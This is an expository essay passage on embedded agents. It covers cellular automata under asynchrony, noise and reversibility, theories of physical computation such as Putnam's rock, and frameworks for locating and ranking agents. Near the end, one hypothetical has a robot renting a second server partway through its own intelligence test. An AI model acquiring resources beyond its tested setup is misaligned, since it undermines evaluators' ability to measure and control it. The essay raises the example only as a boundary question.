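Blok and Bergersen (1999), in *Synchronous versus asynchronous updating in the "game of Life"*, studied how a Life world behaves when each cell updates with probability s at each step. They started from random patterns on grids of up to 512 by 512 cells. When s was above about 0.906 but below 1, so that fewer than about one cell in ten missed its turn, the world eventually froze with 2.6% of its cells alive. Below that value it never settled. Live cells became much more common, and as s approached zero they formed shifting stripes.

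Earlier experimenters reported that updating cells one at a time made Life freeze into labyrinths. They used grids no larger than 20 by 20, and Fatès explains that later work showed that the small grids caused the freezing. Anyone who draws conclusions about large worlds from small simulations risks the same mistake.

The timing of updates can also affect conclusions about whether agents cooperate. In 1992 Martin Nowak and Robert May placed players of the prisoner's dilemma on a grid. In each generation, every player adopted the strategy of the highest scorer in its neighbourhood, itself included. Cooperators and defectors persisted together in constantly changing patterns, which others took as evidence that living in fixed territories favours cooperation. Huberman and Glance, in *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations* (1993), repeated one of these simulations on a grid of 99 by 99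 players with a single defector in the middle. They got the same pattern as Nowak and May when all players updated at once, but when at most one player updated at a time, everyone was defecting within about a hundred generations.

Huberman and Glance concluded that such simulations should update their players one at a time unless something in the real system acts as a clock. Their experiment shows that the way a simulation handles time can determine whether its agents cooperate. But cooperation does not always need a clock. Cooperators also survive in continuous time over a wide range of payoffs, and Huberman and Glance found that cooperation recovered when players acted on out-of-date scores, and increased with longer delays.

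A world can do without a global clock if its rule is more elaborate. Nehaniv (2003), in *Asynchronous Automata Networks Can Emulate Any Synchronous Automata Network*, gives a construction that works for every cellular automaton:

1. Each cell stores its present state, its previous state and a counter that runs 0, 1, 2, 0, 1, 2 and so on.
2. When a cell's turn comes, it does nothing if any neighbour's counter is one behind its own.
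3. Otherwise it advances its counter. Whenever the counter goes from 0 to 1, the cell also applies the original rule.
4. If a neighbour has already taken that step, the cell uses the neighbour's previous state.

The cells can take turns in any order, as long as each one keeps getting turns. Every cell then goes through exactly the states it would have had with a global clock, though distant parts of the grid may be at different stages. The difference in steps is at most about a third of the distance in cells, so two cells 30 apart differ by no more than ten steps. For Life, the construction needs 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 states per cell. Lee, Adachi and colleagues reduced this to eight in *Asynchronous Game of Life*.

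Universal worlds therefore do not need a global clock, and the argument that an embedded agent has limited capacity applies unchanged to worlds without one. But if one cell in this construction stops for good, its neighbours can get only one count ahead of it, their neighbours two, and so on until the whole grid has stopped. This weakness matters for physical machines. Adachi, Peper and Lee, in *Computation by asynchronously updating cellular automata*, describe a different automaton that computes without imitating a clock.

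### Cells that make mistakes

Cells in Life always update correctly, and its patterns tolerate very few errors. If one of a block's four cells dies, the block repairs itself, because the dead cell has exactly three live neighbours and comes back. But if a stray live cell appears directly beside the block, two of the block's cells have four live neighbours and die at the next step. A single error next to the survival agent's heart would therefore stop it.

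Other rules can correct errors indefinitely. In a rule by the mathematician Andrei Toom, each cell takes the majority state among itself, its northern neighbour and its eastern neighbour. Suppose noise has created a square island of wrong cells. The cell at the north-eastern corner changes back because its northern and eastern neighbours are both correct. The cells to its west and south then also have correct northern and eastern neighbours, so they change back at the next step. A five-by-five island disappears in nine steps.

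The lopsided neighbourhood is essential. If each cell instead took the majority of itself and all four of its neighbours, a corner cell of the island would form a majority with its two neighbours inside the island, and the island would stay for ever. Toom proved that his rule can store one bit on an infinite grid even if every cell has a small chance of error at every step.

A reliable computer must do more than remember a bit. Péter Gács and John Reif built one in three dimensions by making many copies of each cell of a one-dimensional computer, arranging the copies in a plane and correcting them with Toom's rule. Gács had also proved in 1986, with a far more complicated construction, that a single row of cells is enough. Groups of cells act together as larger, more reliable cells, groups of these form still larger ones, and so on without end.

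These results fit Braverman and colleagues' thesis that noise limits the memory of a bounded system, because the reliable automata get unlimited memory from an unlimited number of cells. The results also show that a universal world can contain agents despite random errors, but part of every agent has to be devoted to repair. This greatly reduces how much an agent can remember. For example, an agent of 10,000 cells that stores each bit in 100 copies can remember only 100 bits.

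### Reversible worlds

In Life, a single live cell on an empty grid dies and leaves the grid empty. An empty grid also stays empty, so nobody can tell from an empty grid what came before it. The basic laws of physics do not merge different states in this way, which is why erasing a bit on a real computer gives off heat. Life also conserves nothing that could serve as energy. A block persists without a supply of energy, and a pattern called a glider gun sends out a new glider every 30 steps for ever.

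In a *reversible* cellular automaton, every pattern has exactly one predecessor. Edward Fredkin found a simple way to construct one from any two-state rule. Each cell applies the rule as usual, and then switches the result to the opposite state if the cell was alive one step earlier. With 1 for alive, 0 for dead and ⊕ for "one or the other but not both", this gives

```
next       =   rule(now)  ⊕  previous
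previous   =   rule(now)  ⊕  next
```

The second line has the same form as the first, so the world runs equally well in both directions.

Norman Margolus's billiard-ball automaton of 1984 comes closer to physics because it also conserves the number of particles. It divides the grid into blocks of two by two cells and shifts the division by one cell diagonally after every step. A particle alone in its block moves to the opposite corner, and two particles on one diagonal move to the other. All other blocks stay as they are. Every step is reversible, and the automaton can still carry out any computation.

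An agent in such a world faces difficulties that don't arise in Life. When a block in Life repairs itself, a damaged pattern and an undamaged one turn into the same pattern. Under a reversible rule, two different states of the whole world can't turn into the same state, so an agent can repair itself only if some trace of the damage ends up elsewhere, for instance as a particle that flies away. Likewise, an agent that clears a cell of its memory has to push the old contents into its surroundings. The agent therefore needs room around it for this waste, and it also needs a supply of particles if it is to grow.

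The argument about the agent's boundary also holds in these worlds, because it depends only on the rule being local. The limit on capacity also holds, and it tightens again because the agent has to store or export whatever it would otherwise erase. Beer's figures for the glider do not apply here, because they describe only Life's rule.

Survival means something different in a finite reversible world, because the world must eventually return to the pattern it started from. It has a finite number of possible patterns, and no two of them lead to the same next pattern. If the survival agent's heart is destroyed, it will therefore form again, although on a grid of a few hundred cells this could take far longer than the universe has existed.

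## Finding computations and agents in physical systems

Beer could work out when a glider dies because he had first defined which patterns count as gliders. Orseau and Ring's programmers know where their agent starts because they filled in the square themselves. But someone who has only a complete description of a world, in cells or in atoms, has to find out which algorithms the world runs, and where, before they can score the agents in it. Philosophers call the relation between a physical system and the abstract computation it performs *implementation*. Some have argued that every object runs every program, so looking for implementations is pointless.

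### The rock that computes everything

On the simplest account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to work by Hilary Putnam in the 1960s, a system performs a computation if one can match its physical states with the computation's states so that the changes in one mirror the changes in the other. One of the encyclopedia's examples is a rock in the morning sun. Suppose it warms from 10 degrees to 11, 12 and 13. If one matches 10 and 12 with the symbol 0, and 11 and 13 with the symbol 1, the rock has computed 0101, like a machine that keeps switching between two states. If one instead matches 10 and 11 with 0, and 12 and 13 with 1, the same rock has computed 0011.

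In 1988 Putnam turned this into a general proof, which Chalmers (1996) reconstructs in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* Putnam argued that an object is never in exactly the same total state twice, because it is always exposed to radiation from some natural clock. To show that any object runs a machine that goes through the states ABABABA between 12:00 and 12:07, he defined A as any condition the object was in during the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes, and B as any condition it was in during the other three. The same method works for any finite-state machine without inputs. For machines with inputs and outputs, Putnam claimed only that an object implements every machine that would give the same outputs for the same inputs. John Searle similarly argued that the wall behind him was running WordStar, an early word processor.

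If Putnam is right, saying that a world contains a certain agent is uninformative, because that world contains all the others too. *Computation, Implementation, Cognition* points out that a single brain would then have infinitely many different minds.

### What the rock would have done

Chalmers objects that Putnam's matching covers only what actually happened. A machine's table specifies what follows each state, however the machine reached it. If a cloud had covered the sun at 12:03, the rock might have cooled and left the sequence. The table may also contain states that a given run never reaches, and nothing in the rock corresponds to them. Putnam's rock therefore reproduces only a *trace* of the machine, the list of states in one run.

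This reply is especially strong for agents, because a policy gives an action for every history, including the many that never occur. The Legg–Hutter measure adds up an agent's success across environments, most of which it will never meet. A recording of a chess champion's moves is a trace of her policy, and a player who repeated those moves in the next game would lose. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, answered Chalmers by defending a weaker result, that every open system implements the trace of such a machine over a limited time. Even if he is right, a trace is not enough to determine an agent's Legg–Hutter score.

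Chalmers then found that his own requirement was too easy to meet, because an object needs only a reliable clock and a dial (a part that stays wherever it is set). Suppose a machine alternates between A and B if it starts in A, and between C and D if it starts in C. With the dial at 1, successive ticks of the clock stand for A, B, A, B. Had the dial been at 2, they would have stood for C, D, C, D. Every "would have" statement in the table is therefore true of the object, and the same method works for any machine without inputs.

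Inputs make this harder, but an object that records all its inputs can still meet the definition. Consider two machines that always output 0. The first does nothing else, while the second checks whether each input is prime and then outputs 0 either way. If the first machine has a dial and a record of its past inputs, it meets the definition of the second, because the record determines which state the second would be in.

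Chalmers's solution is to give states an internal structure. In a *combinatorial state automaton*, a state consists of many parts, like the squares of a Turing machine's tape or the cells of the Game of Life, and the rule for each part depends on the others. An implementation must have a separate physical region for each part, and the rule must hold for every combination of the parts' states. An arbitrary system, such as a rock, can meet this condition only if each part records the previous states of all the parts. With three parts, the records triple in length at every step. After 100 steps they are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times their original length, which is too long for any real rock to store.

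Chalmers acknowledges two remaining difficulties. An impostor of astronomical size would still count as an implementation, although it seems to have the wrong kind of causal structure. The definition also excludes some genuine computers. A computer with virtual memory moves a stored value from one place to another as space becomes free, so no fixed region corresponds to the value. A glider raises the same problem, since it soon leaves the cells it started in.

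Chalmers accepts that most objects implement several automata and that people choose which one to talk about, but whether an object implements a given automaton is still a matter of fact. Because one computer can run two AI programs at once, an intelligence score has to apply to the combination of a computer and an automaton it implements.

### Other ways to exclude the rock

According to *Triviality Arguments Reconsidered*, defenders of the computational theory of mind generally agree that unrestricted matching would undermine the theory, and respond by adding restrictions. An obvious suspicion is that the person who draws up the matching does all the computing. *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn* notes that by Putnam's method, even a list of whole numbers runs any program, with the number n standing for the nth step. Such a matching only lists the steps of the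 computation, which somebody has to find by running the program.

Requiring that a matching take much less work to apply than the computation itself would be better than requiring it to be short. The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions an account based on length, measured by the shortest program that turns the physical description into the computational one. But "run this program and match its nth step with the nth minute" is a short instruction if the program is short, so a limit on length wouldn't rule it out. Such a limit also makes implementation depend on a reference machine.

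Neal Anderson and Gualtiero Piccinini proposed a different test in 2024. An observer must be able to learn exactly as much about the future of the computation from a physical state as from the computational state it stands for. The rock fails because its temperature gives too much information. An observer who measures 12 degrees knows that this is the second 0 in the sequence, which nobody could tell from the 0 alone.

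Piccinini (2018), in *Physical Computation*, had earlier defended a *mechanistic* account. On this account, a computer is a mechanism whose parts have the function of processing states by a rule that does not depend on what the parts are made of. A rock is not a computer because its parts have no such function. The account also allows for errors by computers. If a worn-out calculator gives 5 for 2 + 2, Piccinini's account implies that it failed to add, whereas an account based only on causes implies that it correctly computed some other function.

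The same question arises for Wyeth's clean-up robot when radiation flips bits in its computer. If an agent is its policy, the irradiated robot is a different agent. Calling it a damaged version of the old one requires a standard for what its parts are supposed to do. Such a standard is easier to find for a robot, which has a designer, than for a pattern that formed by chance. Maley (2023), in *Medium Independence and the Failure of the Mechanistic Account of Computation*, objects to the other half of Piccinini's definition, independence from the material, because too many things compute on one reading of it and the brain's own computations don't count on the other.

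*Representational* accounts require a computer's states to stand for something. Jerry Fodor summed this up as "no computation without representation". The requirement rules out rocks as computers only if we can't freely choose what their states represent. It also fits badly with computer science, where a machine may process strings of letters that mean nothing. Horsman and colleagues, whom the encyclopedia lists among those who restrict the matching, instead require that the computation's next steps be predictable from the physical states.

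Chalmers's conditions are the most useful for finding agents in a model world, because anyone who knows the world's rule can check them without first deciding what the parts are for or what they mean.

### Bridge hypotheses

An embedded agent has to solve the same problem about itself, because it must work out which part of the world it is. Bensinger (2020) describes the task in *Naturalized Induction* as designing a prediction method that treats itself, its data and its conclusions as parts of the physical world. He proposes that such an agent should have *physical hypotheses*, which describe the world, and *bridge hypotheses*, which link the world to the agent's experience.

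Bensinger's example is an agent called Cai, which sees a series of colours: cyan, magenta and yellow. Cai supposes that it is the middle tile of a three-by-three grid of black, white and grey tiles, and that each colour comes from one of its four neighbours. Two explanations fit what it has seen so far:

- The bridge is simple: cyan means black, yellow means white and magenta means grey. The rules by which tiles change are complicated and have exceptions.
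- The rules are simple: neighbouring grey and white tiles swap, and nothing else changes. The bridge has an exception, because a grey tile to the north looks cyan.

The explanations predict different colours in the future, so Cai's expectations depend on how heavily it penalises complexity in each kind of hypothesis. If the penalty on complicated bridges is too small, Cai could believe that the universe is a single apricot and that each of its atoms has its own link to some elaborate experience. Putnam's rock illustrates the same problem, since a loose enough matching can extract anything from any object. If the penalty on bridges is too large, Cai will conclude that the world consists of objects shaped just like its own sensations.

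*Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?* notes that these penalties are hard to set, and that a framework that works for one kind of brain may fail to predict what the agent will experience after someone extends its visual system onto new hardware. One reader replied that agents shouldn't try to do without bridges, because the idea of a physical world is so powerful and using it requires some link from that world to perceptions.

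AIXI has no separate bridge hypotheses, but each of its programs has to produce observations, so a program based on physics must also contain a bridge. If the bridge takes 1,000 bits to describe, it adds at most 1,000 bits to AIXI's total prediction loss, which seems tolerable. Extra bits can do much more harm when an agent has to act. An agent that earns a reward only by entering the right 20-bit password needs about half a million attempts on average, and every further bit doubles that number.

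Predicting observations also makes some strange hypotheses look simple. In the interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Filan and Kosoy discuss what happens when someone throws a towel over an AI's camera. "The laws of physics change whenever every pixel is black" is a short addition to a program that outputs pixels. If it takes ten extra bits, the hypothesis has about a thousandth of the weight of ordinary physics, so the agent has to take it seriously. Stated in terms of atoms, the same hypothesis would need a long description of the camera and the towel, and no physicist would consider it.

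### One Turing machine inside another

One proposal for finding agents from the outside represents the agent as a Turing machine A and the world as a Turing machine M. In the strict version, M contains A if every state of A has a counterpart in M, and from that counterpart M reads, writes and moves just as A would, then passes to the counterpart of A's next state. M then runs A much as a program calls a subroutine. A computer can quickly check whether M contains A in this sense.

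The strict version lets an agent stop existing, because M need not run A again. But while M runs A, it can do nothing else and nothing can interrupt it, so the rest of the world still cannot change while the agent thinks. In the weak version, M may take other steps between two steps of A. M's table need only contain *some* path to the right counterpart, so M can also take another path and never return, as it would if an anvil fell on the agent.

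The weak version is so permissive that the triviality argument applies again. If the machines use only the symbols 0 and 1, each working state of A needs one instruction for reading 0 and one for reading 1. An instruction writes one of two symbols and moves left, right or not at all, so there are six possible instructions and 36 possible pairs. If M has 36 states, one for each pair, and its instructions for reading 0 lead through all 36 in a loop, then every working state of A has a counterpart in M with the same pair of instructions. Some path also leads from that counterpart to the counterpart of A's next state. M therefore contains every possible agent.

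The definition goes wrong because it compares only the tables of rules, so M might overwrite the agent's tape between two steps or never take the required path. Chalmers's remedy would be to require that M leave the agent's tape alone and reliably continue with its next step. Without exceptions, however, this would rule out any agent that a falling anvil could crush. Chalmers suggests that the requirement might not apply in extraordinary circumstances. A workable definition would have to specify which interruptions count as accidents to an agent and which show that there was no agent.

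Both versions also look for one particular way of writing the agent's program. Accepting any program that computes the same function would be better, but then no general method could decide whether a world contains the agent.

### Joint beliefs about physics and computations

Kosoy and Alexander Appel's *infra-Bayesian physicalism* builds a theory of agents around the question of which programs a universe runs. Each hypothesis is a joint belief about the physical history of the universe and the outputs of programs, rather than a description of the world through the agent's sensors. An agent can be unsure of program outputs as well as physical history, because it may not know how a long calculation will turn out. The two are often connected. For example, someone who runs a program on a laptop knows that the number on the screen will be the program's output, even if they don't yet know what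 that number is.

In this theory, a universe runs a program if the physical world would look different had the program's output been different. Suppose a noisy screen shows the program's output, 0 or 1, correctly nine times in ten. The chances of seeing 0 and 1 are 0.9 and 0.1 if the output is 0, and 0.1 and 0.9 if it is 1. These distributions overlap by 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, so the probability that the universe is not running the program is at most 0.2. The rock warms up in the same way whatever a word processor's output would be, so the overlap is complete and there is no reason to think that the rock runs the word processor.

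The agent finds itself by applying this test to its own source code. To check whether a hypothesis predicts that it will enter a red room, the agent considers what its program would do on seeing one. If the physical world would differ depending on whether the program lifts the left hand or the right, the hypothesis implies that the agent exists and sees a red room. The agent therefore needs no separate bridge hypotheses. The number of copies of the agent makes no difference, and Kosoy doubts that this number is well defined. Two servers running an AI in different rooms look like two copies, but it is unclear whether one computer that calculates every byte twice to catch errors also counts as two.

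The test does not work with ordinary probabilities, because it would then count more or less every program as always running. The theory therefore uses a set of probability distributions instead of one, and judges each option by the worst case in the set. If the chance of heads could be anything from 0.3 to 0.7, a bet that pays $10 on heads is worth $3. Such a set can also describe part of the world and leave the rest open, for instance by predicting every second bit the agent sees and none of the others. This relaxes the realisability assumption, which an embedded agent cannot meet with exact models.

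Kosoy and Appel also define a measure of intelligence:

```
g   =   −log P(a randomly chosen policy does at least as well as the agent)
```

If one in 1,024 randomly chosen policies does at least as well as the agent, the agent scores 10 bits. Unlike the Legg–Hutter measure, this measure evaluates a program in worlds that may or may not run it. The score depends on the prior over hypotheses, the goal, and the method of choosing random policies. The suggested method favours simple policies. The measure has no obvious counterpart of AIXI, since no agent can have an infinite score, but agents with arbitrarily high finite scores should exist.

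The theory's most serious known problem comes from its test for whether a universe runs a program. The test can show that a program is running but never that it isn't, because a closer look at the physics might reveal some effect of the program's output. As a result, the agent's goals must satisfy a *monotonicity principle*, under which running more programs can never make things worse. Suppose an agent cares only about its own experiences and can have just two, seeing a red room and seeing a green one. It must rank having neither as the worst outcome and having both as the best, even if the red room is a torture chamber. The destruction of the universe is always the worst possible outcome, yet people can easily imagine fates worse than death. Kosoy has said that every solution she knows of requires accepting some strange philosophical conclusion.

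The theory deals with ontology identification by making goals refer to computations instead of atoms. An agent that wants diamonds would value computations that simulate diamonds in a specified theory of physics, so its designers still have to choose that theory. Kosoy and Appel initially worked out the mathematics only for finite sets of programs and physical states, and they did not prove how well such agents learn.

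### Whether the boundary is a fact or a choice

The Turing machine proposal and infra-Bayesian physicalism both start from the agent's program and look for it in the world. Without a program to look for, someone has to decide which parts of the world are agents. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that this decision always depends on a *reference frame*, a set of commitments that the system itself does not determine. They take four conditions for agency, largely from a 2009 definition by Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues, and argue that each depends on such a commitment.

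Identifying an agent requires drawing a boundary between it and its environment. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person using a stick, which one can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings. Likewise, one can draw the boundary of a learning program around its whole neural network or only the last few layers, and the best policy may depend on that choice.

An agent must also be the source of its actions. A bird flapping its wings seems to qualify, while a wall knocked down by a wrecking ball does not. Zachary Kenton and colleagues developed a formal test for finding agents in a causal model, but its result depends on which variables the modeller includes.

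The third condition is that an agent must have a goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees behaves as if that were its goal, and one could say that a rock's goal is to convince everyone that it is a rock. If every outcome has a reward of zero, any behaviour is optimal. Finally, an agent has to adapt. A thermostat that heats a room only when it is cold adapts if any change in output counts, but not if adapting means changing its rule for when to heat.

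Abel and colleagues make a good case that someone has to choose, but they also make the stronger claim that the choices are arbitrary. Some choices have consequences that the observer doesn't control. In a cellular automaton, once an observer picks a region, the automaton's rule determines which cells can influence that region and must therefore count as its inputs.

A similar reply applies to goals. If we assume that a working thermostat has the goal of keeping the room at 20 degrees, we can predict that it will turn on the heating when someone opens a window. Assuming that the rock has a goal doesn't help us predict anything that we couldn't already predict from its weight and shape. Abel and colleagues mention this kind of test, which goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, as one possible way to choose a frame. They leave open which principles for choosing a frame are defensible,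 and have not yet formally defined what a frame is.

The Legg–Hutter measure avoids all of these choices except where to draw the boundary between agent and environment, which it takes as given. It puts the goal in the environment, treats whatever comes out of the action channel as the agent's action, and doesn't require the agent to adapt, although agents that don't adapt score badly.

### Bennett's computational dualism

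Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, thinks it is a mistake to call software intelligent in the first place. He writes f₁ for a program, f₂ for the interpreter that turns it into behaviour, and f₃ for the world in which that behaviour succeeds or fails. The result is then

```
f₃(f₂(f₁))
```

Suppose the program is 01, and a robot has to turn left and then right to reach a door. The robot succeeds if its computer reads 0 as "left" and 1 as "right", but hits a wall if the computer reads them the other way round. Success depends on f₂(f₁), the program f₁ as interpreted by the computer f₂, so a claim about f₁ alone has no definite meaning. Bennett calls the habit of making such claims *computational dualism*, after Descartes, who believed that an immaterial mind moves the body through a gland in the brain.

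Bennett's main example is Leike and Hutter's result that AIXI's score depends on the reference machine. The analogy is loose, as he partly admits. The reference machine determines which environments count as simple and need not be the computer that runs the agent. The measure also rates policies, which correspond to f₂(f₁), so it already includes the interpreter. The Heating Up game would be a better example, because two computers with the same policy get different results in it.

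Bennett's alternative is f₂(f₃(f₁)), where f₂ is the laws of nature, f₃ is an environment that runs on them, and f₁ is the mind, which is part of that environment. He starts with the possible states of the environment and treats a fact as the set of states in which it is true. An *abstraction layer* is a finite vocabulary of facts, such as all the facts about one particular computer. A statement is any combination of these facts that can be true together. A task consists of incomplete statements as inputs and the correct ways of completing them. A policy is a statement that every output must include.

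Suppose a vocabulary contains three independent facts: the switch is up, the lamp is on, and the radio is on. In one task, the input is "the switch is up", and an output is correct if it includes "the lamp is on". Two policies succeed, "the lamp is on" and "the lamp is on and the switch is up". Of the eight possible statements, four equal or extend the first policy, and only two equal or extend the second.

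Bennett calls the first policy *weaker* and prefers it, on the principle that an explanation should be no more specific than necessary. He cites a proof that preferring weaker policies is the most efficient way to learn from examples if all tasks in the vocabulary are equally likely. In experiments, weak policies generalised at 1.1 to 5 times the rate of simple ones.

Weakness depends on the vocabulary, although it was meant to avoid the subjectivity of program length. With the three facts above, "the lamp is on" and "the radio is on" are equally weak, since each appears in four statements. If we add a fourth fact, "the lamp is on and the radio is off", then "the lamp is on" appears in six statements, while "the radio is on" still appears in four. "The lamp is on" is now the weaker policy, even though the world has not changed.

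Bennett's upper bound on intelligence therefore also requires the best possible vocabulary, and he notes that finding it would mean searching an infinite space. That space includes very odd vocabularies, because any set of states counts as a fact, even "the rock is in a condition it was in during the first, third, fifth or seventh minute". Somebody also has to specify what makes a task in one vocabulary the same task in another. Putnam exploits this problem of matching descriptions in his argument.

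### Ranking agents within a frame

A definition that depends on a frame can still rank agents if everyone uses the same frame. Suppose three household robots each have a small computer on board and a link to a large server, and a tester scores them with and without the server:

| | Robot alone | Robot and server |
|---|---|---|
| Robot A | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Robot B | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Robot C | 0.2 | 0.5 |

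A beats B if the boundary goes around only the robot, but their order reverses if it also includes the server. Both rankings are correct because they compare different systems. C comes last with either boundary.

There is no formula for converting B's 0.3 into its 0.9, as there is for converting a speed measured from a train into one measured from the platform. The tester has to run the tests again for each boundary, and can only hope that reasonable boundaries mostly give similar results.

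It is also unclear what the same frame means for very different systems. For example, drawing a boundary around a robot's casing doesn't show where to draw one around an ant colony. The interaction loop solves this by connecting every system to the same channels and counting whatever is at the other end as the agent. This is an advantage of the dualistic formalism, and it works as long as the agent remains the system that the tester connected. If robot B uses its link to rent a second server halfway through a test, the tester has to decide whether the server is now part of the agent or only a tool, and therefore whether to include it in the next test.
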